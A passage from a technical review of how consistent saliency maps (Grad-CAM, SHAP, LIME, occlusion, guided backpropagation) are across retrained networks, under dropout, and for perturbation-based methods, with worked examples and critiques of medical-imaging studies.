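For DenseNet-121 networks that detect oedema (fluid build-up) in chest X-rays, the consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients, so the logistic regression identified the right network about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. For single networks trained on MNIST, the consistency was below 0.07 whatever the design. The X-ray networks may have scored higher because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

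Consistency depends on how well a logistic regression can tell two networks' maps apart, so a small difference can lower it as much as a large one if it is systematic. Suppose two networks produce identical maps except for one pixel, which always scores 0.010 in the first network's maps and 0.011 in the second's. The regression can learn to separate the two sets perfectly, so the consistency is 0, although the correlation between the maps is almost 1. A consistency of 0.33 therefore does not mean that the maps agree on a third of their content. Watson and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to detect small changes.

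The measure can also miss large differences, because it never compares the two networks' maps of the same image. Suppose one network highlights the left half of every odd-numbered image and the right half of every even-numbered one, and the other network does the reverse. Their maps disagree on every image, but both networks produce the same mixture of left and right maps, so the logistic regression does no better than chance and the consistency is 1.

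Some of the differences Watson and colleagues found were clearly more than a slight shift in one pixel. On the X-rays, the networks' SHAP maps differed in the lungs and around the heart as well as in the background. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier trained with a bowl-shaped loss, had a consistency of 0.94 on MNIST. This agrees well with the high SNR of the simplest linear networks in Woerl and colleagues' experiments.

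### Heart recordings and the puzzle of Grad-CAM

Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, using more than 870,000 recordings. They computed the Pearson correlation between maps from networks trained for the same diagnosis with different seeds. SmoothGrad had the highest average, 0.82, although it had done worst on the chest X-rays. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.29, and most other methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Grad-CAM varied most from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

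On photographs, however, Grad-CAM was the most consistent method. The results conflict partly because of how the studies measured consistency. Take two Grad-CAM maps with four cells each, (3, 2, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, because all the scores are positive and of similar size. Their Pearson correlation is −1, because every cell above the average in one map is below it in the other. If half the networks in a collection produce the first map and half the second, the SNR is 5, higher than any value Woerl and colleagues measured.

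The SNR of unrelated maps is also higher if they contain no negative scores. With 30 networks, random noise has an SNR of 0.18, which rises to about 0.68 if its negative values are set to zero. If Woerl and colleagues kept only the positive part of each Grad-CAM map, as the standard definition requires, their SNR of 0.748 for the intermediate layer of VGG19 is hardly better than chance. Their SNR of 2.363 for the last layer of ResNet18 is still well above this particular baseline.

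The correlation between maps also depends on their resolution. For two unrelated maps with $n$ independent cells, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.14 for a map of 7 × 7 cells but 0.41 for a map with only seven. The ECG network has 22 convolutional layers and halves the length of the signal every two layers, so few cells may remain near the end. If Arends and colleagues used the last layer, as is usual, large swings in the correlation are unsurprising.

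The type of signal may also contribute. A typical Imagenette photograph has one main object for Grad-CAM to locate. In a heartbeat signal, several parts of the curve can indicate the same diagnosis, and different networks may rely on different parts. The choice of layer alone changed Grad-CAM's SNR by a factor of two in ResNet18, so we can't assume Grad-CAM will be steady on a new kind of data or at a new layer without measuring it again.

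Guided Grad-CAM's low score is easier to explain. If the Grad-CAM patch moves to another part of the heartbeat, the fine detail at the old position disappears, even if the guided backpropagation map stays the same.

### Traces of the initial weights

Part of a map can come directly from the random starting weights, as with a corner pixel that is black in every training image. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) gives an extreme example from biology. The task is to recognise corals under heat stress from a dataset of 13 samples, each with 90,579 measurements of gene activity, proteins, metabolites and microbes. After 20 training steps, the software ranks the measurements by the size of their gradients and keeps the top 1300.

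Victor compared the selections using an index that is 0 for random selections and 1 for identical ones. When only the seed changed, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06 for the four types of measurement. When the seed stayed the same but some of the training samples changed, it was between 0.13 and 0.30. The selection therefore depended more on the starting weights than on which corals were in the training set. A t-test, which has no random start, selected the same measurements unless the samples changed.

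This was not apparent from the networks' performance. With the selected measurements, a network ranked a stressed sample above an unstressed one about 90% of the time, but it did equally well with measurements chosen at random. Earlier versions of the paper had used the gradients to rank the types of measurement by biological importance, and had placed proteins well above gene activity. Victor withdrew that claim in November 2026.

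The starting weights had an unusually strong influence here because the learning rate was low and training was short, so the weights that process the measurements changed little before the selection. The gradients were also those of the network's internal representation rather than a class score. An image network trained for many passes over thousands of pictures should retain much less influence from its starting weights. Woerl and colleagues still saw differences between networks that shared starting weights, so other factors also cause variation.

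### Does disagreement make a map wrong?

Suppose that two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every training example and that the label depends on their common value. One training run may learn $f = x_1$ and another $f = x_2$, and the two networks will be equally accurate. Their input gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of zero, although each describes its own network exactly. Photographs contain many features that are nearly redundant in this way, such as a dog's ears and its muzzle. Woerl and colleagues viewed the maps of many networks in sequence and suggest that the maps vary partly because the networks focus on different features of the same class.

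Watson and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the layers of their MNIST networks trained with different seeds. SVCCA compares two layers by their patterns of activity over many images, and reordering the units does not affect the result. The final layers were very similar, but the convolutional layers were very different, so the networks reached similar outputs through different intermediate features. This makes it plausible that they also relied on different parts of the image, but does not prove it, because different intermediate steps can produce the same overall function.

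For their second argument, Watson and colleagues measured the quality of the maps by infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input, and sensitivity, the amount by which a map changes when the input changes slightly. Both correlated weakly with consistency (0.4 for infidelity and −0.3 for sensitivity). Since infidelity is an error, the more consistent maps were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Watson and colleagues conclude that the trained networks, not the saliency methods, cause the inconsistency, but weak correlations over a few network designs and two datasets cannot establish that. The weak correlations do mean that a good quality score is no evidence that a map will recur after retraining.

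A more direct approach is to alter the highlighted parts of the input and see whether the network's performance drops. Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 30% of each ECG with noisy interpolated values, 1% at a time. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Replacing the points SmoothGrad scored highest lowered it to about 0.50, while replacing those Grad-CAM scored highest lowered it only to 0.92. Grad-CAM often highlighted stretches that the network hardly needed, so its variation between seeds probably doesn't just reflect differences between the networks. But the test favours SmoothGrad, since adding noise does the most damage where the gradient is large.

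Two networks can even give identical outputs and have opposite maps. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An additional token collects the information for the final classification. A popular way to make a map is to apply the final classification step to each patch token and use the resulting class score as that patch's value. When they trained small transformers on artificial images, the object could score higher than the background, as expected, with one seed and lower with another, even though the task and data were the same.

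They also proved that maps can differ even when the networks' outputs are identical. Their theorem concerns a toy transformer with an adjustable number $\alpha$ in its weights. Every positive $\alpha$, and every $\alpha$ of −1 or less, gives the same optimal outputs. But the object scores higher on average than the background if $\alpha$ is positive, and lower if $\alpha$ is −1 or less. The difference between the two average scores approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows large in either direction. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for all of these maps.

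These maps do not use gradients. The theorem cannot apply to the input gradient, because two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives. But Grad-CAM also depends on a layer inside the network, so a similar example is possible. Suppose two ResNets are identical except that one shifts its final feature maps one cell to the right before global average pooling. Pooling ignores position, so both networks produce the same score, apart from anything lost at the edge. But the Grad-CAM map shifts by one cell, or 32 pixels, even though both networks use the same parts of the image.

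Arends and colleagues appeal to the principle that networks that compute the same function should have similar maps. Their results do not test this principle, because networks that perform equally well on 1351 test ECGs can still compute different functions.

### Explaining the network or explaining the data

Differences between seeds matter a great deal to someone who uses networks to study a disease, but not to someone auditing one particular network. When networks are used to study a disease, Woerl and colleagues count the initial weights, the order of the batches and the network's architecture as extrinsic factors.

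In their view, the variation means that some single maps must be incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. In the example with two equal measurements, each map omits one of them. Someone who published only the first map would report that $x_1$ predicts the label and $x_2$ does not. That is true of the network, but in the data both measurements predict the label.

Ozer and colleagues go further and argue that a map should depend only on the input image, so even different architectures should give the same result. But on the chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 54.5% with a ResNet-34 and 77.1% with an EfficientNet-B0, a much larger gap than between seeds. Their requirement makes sense for finding an object that has one correct location, but a map that depended only on the image could never reveal a fault in a network. For locating disease, Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained specifically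 to outline it. Two of these, trained separately, agreed almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.976.

Watson and colleagues treat low consistency as a warning that networks may rely on accidental patterns in the data. They mention pneumonia classifiers that had learned to recognise the hospital from a metal token in the X-ray. High consistency does not rule out this problem, because if the token predicts pneumonia well in the training data, networks with every seed may learn to use it, and their maps will all highlight it.

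### Agreement for the wrong reason

Maps can also agree because the saliency method depends little on the network. In Eitel and Ritter's experiment, the two most consistent methods were guided backpropagation and LRP. On photographs, guided backpropagation and common versions of LRP respond only weakly to the layers that decide the class. If a method mostly reproduces the input, its maps from ten networks agree because all ten received the same brain scan. Eitel and Ritter did not randomise their networks' weights, so this explanation remains a suspicion, but the possibility is a good reason not to prefer guided backpropagation just because of its 96.6%.

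However, guided backpropagation is not always consistent across seeds. On the heart scans of Ozer and colleagues, the standard deviation of its hit rate over three seeds was half the hit rate. This is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the part of the image that the method redraws depends on the filters the network has learned.

Grad-CAM passes the weight randomisation test more easily, but its maps can be insensitive to the class. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes. They tested Grad-CAM and several of its variants on four network designs and two sets of photographs, and most of the methods failed to distinguish the classes. Some overlap is expected between similar dog breeds, but it also occurred between classes with little in common. Grad-CAM's high SNR on Imagenette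 may therefore be partly because every network locates the main object, whatever evidence it uses to classify it.

The similarity between a trained network's maps and those of a randomised one gives a baseline for judging agreement between seeds. On ECGs, SmoothGrad maps had a high correlation of 0.82 between seeds, but some correlation also remained after Arends and colleagues randomised all the weights of one network. That part of the agreement cannot come from what the networks learned about the heart.

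## What does dropout add?

Dropout can change a saliency map in two ways. During training, its random masks affect the network's final weights. If dropout is still on when someone computes a map, the map also varies from one computation to the next, even though the weights are fixed.

### Dropout during training

When dropout switches off a unit for a training image, that unit contributes nothing to the weight update for that image. Two runs with the same initial weights and data order therefore update their weights differently if their dropout masks differ.

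Watson and colleagues also varied dropout. They measured consistency by how often a classifier could tell two networks' maps apart. The table shows how consistent SHAP maps were for three small MNIST networks when only one training setting changed.

| | Random seed changed | Data order changed | Dropout rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| One convolutional layer | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
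| Two convolutional layers | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.091 |

A consistency of 0.03 to 0.09 means that the classifier identified the right network 95% to 98% of the time. But the last column does not isolate the effect of random masks, because Watson and colleagues changed the dropout rate. Maps from networks trained with rates of 20% and 50% could differ because of the rate itself, not just chance. A cleaner experiment would keep the rate, initial weights and data order fixed and change only the seed for the masks.

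Removing dropout would not make retraining reproduce the same maps. Watson and colleagues' ResNet18 had no dropout, and its consistency was still 0 when they changed either the seed or the data order.

In principle, training with dropout could even make maps from different runs more alike. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, 1, and a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ should output 1. Without dropout, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, but their gradient maps don't overlap. Dropping each input half the time, and doubling it otherwise, adds $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to the expected squared error. This penalty is 1 for either solution but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so every training run converges toward equal weights. Deep networks usually apply dropout to hidden units and have many separate solutions, so the benefit may not carry over to them.

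### Dropout left on by mistake

Libraries such as PyTorch apply dropout whenever a network is in training mode, so the user has to switch to evaluation mode before computing a map. If they forget, dropout makes the map vary randomly between runs. The map can also depend on the other images in the batch, because batch normalisation in training mode uses the current batch's statistics. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports that its Grad-CAM maps come from one network, trained with seed 42, in evaluation mode with dropout off.

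A small example shows how much dropout can change a Grad-CAM map. Suppose a network's last two feature maps each respond to a different region of the image. Global average pooling gives 0.5 for each, and both have a class weight of 1, so the score is 1. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 then sets each pooled number to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps its average the same. This has the same effect on the score as changing the class weight to 0 or 2. Grad-CAM therefore weights each feature map by 0 or 2, apart from a constant factor.

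| Pooled numbers kept | Channel weights | Score | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 2) | 2 | Both regions, twice as bright |
| First only | (2, 0) | 1 | First region only |
| Second only | (0, 2) | 1 | Second region only |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | Blank |

All four outcomes are equally likely. Their average is (1, 1), the map with dropout off, but no single draw produces that map. One map in four is blank, and half show only one region. The score is still 1 for those one-region maps, so a reader can't tell from it that half the map is missing.

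Each channel weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the maps from 25 independent draws reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. If the aim is only to get the ordinary map, switching dropout off gives it exactly in one computation.

Real networks have hundreds of channels, so the effect is usually smaller. If 100 channels contributed equally to each region, the standard deviation would be 0.1 for a single draw. The effect also depends on the dropout rate $p$, because each channel weight varies by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ relative to its average. This variation is 1 at a rate of 50%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.10 at 1%.

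*TrustNet*, a study of stroke detection in brain scans, found a consistently high Pearson correlation between Grad-CAM maps made with dropout on and off. The low dropout rate probably explains this. At a rate of 1%, each pass switched off very few units, so the maps should be similar for almost any kind of image. The study instead attributes the correlation to the similar anatomy of all brains.

### Dropout left on deliberately

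*Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Monte Carlo dropout, which measures a network's uncertainty by the spread of its outputs over many random masks. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) justified this method by interpreting the masks as approximate samples from a Bayesian model. Such a model has a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all the weights that are plausible given the training data, rather than one set of weights.

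The same procedure works for saliency maps. *BayesGrad* (2018) averaged gradient maps over dropout samples for networks that process graphs. In *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2020), Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen applied the procedure to guided backpropagation, using networks that outline polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in images of the colon. For each image, they computed ten guided backpropagation maps with a dropout rate of 0.5, then took the standard deviation at each pixel.

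In two of Wickstrøm and colleagues' examples, the network found the polyp, but the ordinary map also highlighted an area near the left edge of the image. The scores varied little on the polyp and a lot at the edge, which suggests that the edge area was less important. In a third example, the network missed the polyp, and none of the highlighted areas had a reliably high score. The examples are promising, but the team judged them by eye. A standard deviation estimated from ten samples is also typically off by about a quarter of its value.

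The position of the dropout layers is also a problem. In this network they came after the encoder, the convolutional layers that extract features from the image, so the encoder's filters were the same in every sample. Guided backpropagation depends largely on the early filters, so dropout did not vary the part of the network that probably matters most to guided backpropagation maps.

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) used percentiles instead of a standard deviation. They took networks trained normally with dropout, treated them as Bayesian networks, and computed LRP maps for 100 random dropout masks per ImageNet photograph. If a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, its score is positive in at least about 95 of the 100 maps. For a picture of a castle, the standard LRP map highlighted both the castle and a lamppost, while the 5th-percentile map highlighted only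 the castle.

Bykov and colleagues then removed pixels from 300 photographs, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The 5th-percentile map identified the most relevant pixels more accurately than standard LRP. Variation between masks therefore contains some useful information about the trained network. The test doesn't show whether the same pixels would matter to a retrained network.

Averaging has a clear meaning for some methods. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove that the average input gradient over many masks equals the gradient of the average output, and that the same holds for integrated gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. But an average can hide distinct patterns. For one picture of trousers, Bykov and colleagues sorted the gradient maps from different masks into seven clusters, each highlighting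 the trousers differently.

The proof does not cover Grad-CAM, which sets negative totals to zero. Suppose two feature maps both have the value 1 at some position, with class weights of 1 and −1. With dropout off, the total and the map are both zero there. With dropout at 0.5, the total is 2 when only the first channel survives, and zero or negative otherwise. The average map therefore has a score of 0.5 at that position, a faint highlight that the ordinary map does not have.

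### Uncertainty maps for Grad-CAM

Several medical studies have combined Grad-CAM with Monte Carlo dropout. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* aggregates 50 maps from a VGG-16 with two dropout layers at a rate of 0.5. In a standard VGG-16, both dropout layers come after the last convolution, so the dropout masks change the weight Grad-CAM gives each feature map but not the feature maps.

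*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (Ridwan, 2025) reports that the standard deviation of saliency maps over 20 dropout passes can flag classification mistakes on children's chest X-rays. It exceeded 0.4 in critical regions for 83% of false positives, but only 12% of true positives. This would be useful to doctors, but the evidence has gaps. A standard ResNet-50 has no dropout, and Ridwan does not say where the dropout layers were added. If the maps run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.4 is also remarkably high, because the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5.

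The number of cases behind the 83% figure is also unclear. The reported precision and recall imply eight false positives in the test set, and no whole number of cases out of eight gives 83%. A larger evaluation in the same paper had 36 false positives, so the figure may mean 30 out of 36. Ridwan also did not check whether the network's predicted probability would have flagged the same mistakes without maps.

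*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a prediction's uncertainty as a warning that its saliency map may be unstable. As the researchers added more noise to images, the uncertainty estimated from 50 dropout passes rose, and the SSIM of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps fell. Noise would be expected to cause both changes, so this trend alone does not show that uncertain predictions have less stable maps among equally clear images.

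### Low uncertainty from an insensitive method

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, compared guided backpropagation with integrated gradients on small colour photographs and pictures of faces. They varied the network in four ways, including dropout and separate training runs. In their example images, guided backpropagation varied less every time. They concluded that it gives "highly confident" explanations.

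But guided backpropagation often does badly in weight randomisation tests, so low variation under dropout and agreement between seeds are poor evidence that its maps are right.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's own quality tests do not clearly favour either guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. In one test they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, and in the other they restored those pixels first to a noisy image. For the dropout networks on the colour photographs, guided backpropagation did better on average over the ten classes when they deleted pixels (0.32 against 0.37, where lower is better), but integrated gradients did better when they restored them (0.58 against 0.55, where higher is better).

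In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, the same researchers, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), propose randomisation tests for a map's uncertainty. They argue that this uncertainty should rise as random numbers replace the trained weights, and that it should be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels. On house-price data, separately trained networks passed all four tests, while dropout failed two.

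They reported that dropout passed every test on photographs, but in those tests they checked only whether the uncertainty map became less similar to the original. In their integrated gradients example, the uncertainty map became almost blank as they randomised more layers. Uncertainty therefore fell as the network lost what it had learned, although the test was meant to require it to rise.

### Why dropout can miss differences between retrained networks

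Dropout masks can only remove or rescale what one network has learned. In the earlier example with two regions, one training run might produce class weights of (2, 0) and another (0, 2). Applying dropout to the first network gives (4, 0) or (0, 0). The second region always scores zero, so its estimated uncertainty is zero, even though the other network relies only on that region.

The posterior over a network's weights can have several modes, or separate groups of plausible weights. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains that all dropout samples come from the same parent network and may therefore cover only one mode, while networks trained from different initial weights may reach several. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) notes that people commonly apply dropout only in the last layer, which leaves even less of the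 network free to vary.

Bykov and colleagues (2021) offer some indirect evidence about saliency maps. They placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and computed 100 LRP maps per image, using either dropout or 100 separately trained networks. For the average map, the share of positive scores that fell on the digit was 94% with separate networks and 91% with dropout. For the 95th-percentile map, which shows what at least a few of the maps highlight, the share was 77% with separate networks and 87% with dropout. The separate networks had a cleaner average but more stray highlights in individual maps, as one would expect if their maps differed more from each other.

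*Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) found that the spread of predictions was about 65% larger among separately trained networks than among dropout samples, although dropout matched human uncertainty more closely. Even so, dropout is a doubtful substitute for retraining. *XRelevanceCAM*, a study of tissue images, averages ten passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 to simulate a collection of different networks, but all ten passes use the same trained weights.

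Dropout can also overstate the differences between training runs. If every run produced class weights of (1, 1), retraining would never change the map, but dropout at 0.5 would still give each region a standard deviation as large as its average score. Lowering the rate to 1% would reduce that standard deviation tenfold without changing the training or how often the map recurs. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise warns that the method depends heavily on the dropout rate. An uncertainty map from dropout is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate and the position of the dropout layers.

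## Are perturbation-based methods more stable?

Many people expect occlusion, LIME and SHAP to give more stable maps than gradients do. These methods need only a network's outputs, and a small weight change usually affects the outputs much less than the gradients. But a stable method should also give similar maps after retraining and, if it samples at random, across runs on the same network.

### A guarantee for occlusion

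Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how saliency maps depend on the settings of the method, define the occlusion score at position $i$ as

$$a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is a copy of the image with a patch covering position $i$. Suppose that a weight change turns the network $f$ into $g$, and that their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on the original image and on every occluded copy. Then

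$$\big|a_i^f - a_i^g\big| = \Big|\big[f(x)-g(x)\big] - \big[f(\bar{x}^{\,i})-g(\bar{x}^{\,i})\big]\Big| \le 2\varepsilon$$

If no output changes by more than 0.01, no occlusion score changes by more than 0.02, however much the weights change. The ranking of the patches is also fairly stable. The difference between two patches' scores is $f(\bar{x}^{\,j}) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$, because $f(x)$ cancels, so two patches can swap ranks only if their original scores differed by at most $2\varepsilon$.

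Exact Shapley values have the same guarantee, because each one is a weighted average of differences between two outputs of the same network. But the outputs of the networks being compared must be close for every combination of hidden parts, not just when one patch is hidden at a time.

The earlier network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b)$ illustrates how perturbation-based methods differ from gradients. The table gives its maps at the input (1, 1), with values hidden by setting them to zero.

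| $b$ | $f(1,1)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $f(1,0)$ | Occlusion | Shapley values | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 6.05 | (1.05, −4.00) | (3.525, −1.525) | (6, −4) |
| −0.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.95 | (1.00, −3.95) | (3.475, −1.475) | (1, 1) |

No output in the table changes by more than 0.10, so the occlusion scores could change by at most 0.20. They change by 0.05, while the gradient jumps because a ReLU unit switches off.

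Gradients have no such bound because they measure the effect of an extremely small change to the input. If we lower a pixel by a small amount $h$ and divide the change in output by $h$, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon/h$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. In the example, lowering $x_1$ by 0.001 gives a slope of 6 for the first value of $b$ and 1 for the second, the same jump as in the gradient. Occlusion is steadier because it makes a large change to the input.

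### Where the guarantee stops

LIME fits a regression to the outputs, so its bound depends on the random masks. If each superpixel is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others, and all masks have equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient is the average output with it visible minus the average output with it hidden. This difference again changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. In practice, LIME weights the masks unequally, which can make the bound looser. Even the bound for the equal-weight case requires both networks to receive the same masks.

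Optimised masks have no comparable guarantee. A small change in the outputs can only slightly change the lowest total that the search can reach, but a completely different mask may now reach it. For example, suppose the total is 0.300 when the mask deletes a dog's head and 0.305 when it deletes the legs. If a weight change raises the first total by 0.005 and lowers the second by 0.005, the best mask moves from the head to the legs.

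The guarantee for occlusion is also of little use when all of a map's scores are tiny. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background and covered parts of it with patches 5, 17 or 29 pixels wide. The maps were blank because enough of the ball always remained visible for the network to recognise it. If every score is below $2\varepsilon$, a weight change within the bound can change the map's entire pattern, and software that rescales each map to its own maximum would make the new pattern look as strong as the old one.

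$\varepsilon$ can be large even when accuracy barely changes. In quantisation experiments by Rabbi and colleagues, one network's confidence in an image fell by 0.38, so the bound for that image would be at least 0.76. LIME usually changed more than Grad-CAM in these experiments. An engineer who has compressed a network can measure $\varepsilon$ without extra forward passes, since occlusion already computes every output used in the bound.

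### Retraining

Two separately trained networks may agree closely on ordinary photographs but disagree on photographs with grey squares on them, because training usually includes few or no such images. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, warn that altered images no longer resemble the training data, so an output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden region matters.

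Suppose two networks both assign a probability of 0.98 to "dog" for the same photograph. When a grey square covers the dog's head, the probability falls to 0.40 in the first network and 0.95 in the second, so the head's occlusion scores are 0.58 and 0.03. The second network may rely on the dog's body, or the first may be responding to the grey square itself. In either case, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.55, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

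Eitel and Ritter included occlusion in their comparison of ten networks trained on the same brain scans. As before, the table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring brain regions two networks shared.

| Shared top-10 regions | Total score | Average score per voxel | Patients' total divided by healthy people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
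| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |

Occlusion falls between the two gradient-based methods on all three rankings, so these results don't support a general advantage for perturbation-based methods. Guided backpropagation may lead partly because it depends only weakly on the network, but that doesn't make occlusion any more consistent.

A voxel-by-voxel comparison made occlusion look far worse. After Eitel and Ritter scaled each average map to a maximum of 1, the distance between runs was about 8 to 15 times larger for occlusion than for the other methods. They suggest occlusion's coarse maps may be the reason. If a single bright voxel moves, the Euclidean distance between the old and new maps is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If a bright block of 1000 voxels moves without overlapping its old position, the distance is $\sqrt{2000}$, or about 45, although in both cases one bright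 spot has moved.

Smaller patches would make the comparison fairer, but covering one voxel at a time in a three-dimensional scan would take too long. The coarse patches also lost detail that matters to doctors. Of the four methods, only occlusion produced an average map that did not seem to highlight the hippocampus.

### Optimised masks on brain scans

In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) used optimised masks to compare retrained networks. Alzheimer's disease destroys grey matter, so their masks artificially restored it instead of blurring the image. The masks changed as few places as possible while still making the network mistake patients for healthy people. They made group masks, which each had to work for many patients at once, and separate masks for single scans.

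Masks were compared in two ways. The first, region similarity, is the cosine similarity between two lists of how heavily each mask covers 120 brain regions. The second is the average probability that a network still gives to Alzheimer's disease when the mask applied was designed for a different network or scan. A probability near zero means that the mask still works.

| Masks compared | Region similarity | Remaining probability of Alzheimer's |
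|---|---|---|
| Group masks: same network, patients from two different studies | 0.89 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Group masks: networks retrained on the same scans | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Group masks: networks trained on different selections of scans | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Single-scan masks: same network, same patient | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Single-scan masks: same network, different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Retraining on the same scans changed the masks about as much as retraining on a different selection. Most of the variation therefore came from the random parts of training rather than the choice of patients. The masks varied even though the five networks trained on different selections performed similarly, with balanced accuracies of 86% to 90% on the test set.

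Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that masks from two retrained networks were less alike than masks for two different patients. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares group masks with single-scan masks, for which they used penalties 100 times stronger. The similarity of 0.89 to 0.99 is a better baseline because it also comes from group masks, and 0.69 is still a large drop from it.

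The probabilities after masking are the most direct evidence that the networks themselves differed. Masks that stopped one network from predicting Alzheimer's disease left a retrained network still assigning it an average probability of 82%. The two networks gave very different outputs for the same altered scans, which the $2\varepsilon$ bound excludes. Some of the disagreement may arise because a search that follows one network's gradients can find weaknesses that other networks do not share. Penalizing ragged masks reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

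Still, for all five selections of scans, the five most heavily covered regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, a neighbouring region that the disease also affects. Four of the five masks also covered the fusiform gyri heavily, while regions such as the thalamus were in the top five for only one mask.

Woerl and colleagues mention an initial experiment in which training noise affected a different mask method less than it affected the methods in their main comparison. They give no figures for it. The method also uses integrated gradients to find its masks, so a good result would not clearly favour perturbations over gradients.

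### LIME, and several methods called SHAP

On photographs, LIME was more consistent across seeds than the input gradient but less consistent than Grad-CAM at the last layer. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues measured an SNR of 0.997 for LIME, compared with 0.589 for the input gradient and 2.363 for Grad-CAM. An SNR of 0.997 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.50 between two networks' maps.

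LIME scored higher than the input gradient for all three network designs on both Imagenette and CIFAR-10, but SmoothGrad scored slightly higher than LIME on every network on CIFAR-10. The LIME figures come from only 50 images per dataset, and in a check on four images, LIME did somewhat worse by SSIM than expected from its SNR.

SHAP had the lowest SNR of any method on every network. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, its SNR was 0.386, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.13. This is weaker evidence against perturbation-based methods than it first appears, because some methods in the SHAP family use gradients. Kernel SHAP does not, but GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, much as integrated gradients does, and Deep SHAP builds on the backward rules of DeepLIFT.

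Recent papers use both kinds of SHAP. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies a version of Kernel SHAP to the same superpixels as LIME, about 32 per image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses GradientSHAP and describes the resulting maps as visually noisy, like those of the input gradient and integrated gradients. A reader who sees only the name "SHAP" can't tell which kind of map to expect.

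Woerl and colleagues do not say in the main text which variant of SHAP they used. They ran it on the whole validation set, but limited LIME to 50 images and integrated gradients to a tenth of the set because both required a lot of computation. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, needs many passes through the network for every image, so they probably used a faster, gradient-based variant. If so, SHAP's low SNR is not evidence against perturbation-based methods.

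Watson and colleagues found the opposite order, with SHAP more consistent than integrated gradients on chest X-rays. SHAP was also more consistent for a small convolutional network on MNIST, scoring 0.065 compared with 0 for integrated gradients. They call SHAP "permutation-based" but do not name the estimator.

If their SHAP maps did come from random samples, noise could have raised the consistency score. In the earlier example, the two networks' maps differ only at one pixel (0.010 against 0.011), and the consistency is 0. If random sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to that pixel, the best possible classifier is right only about 54% of the time, and the consistency rises to 0.92 even though the maps are less reliable. The same noise would lower the SNR, so the two studies might rank a sampled method differently even if they ran it on identical networks.

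### Running the method twice

Unlike plain gradients or occlusion, LIME can give a different map each time it runs on a fixed network, because it draws new masks.

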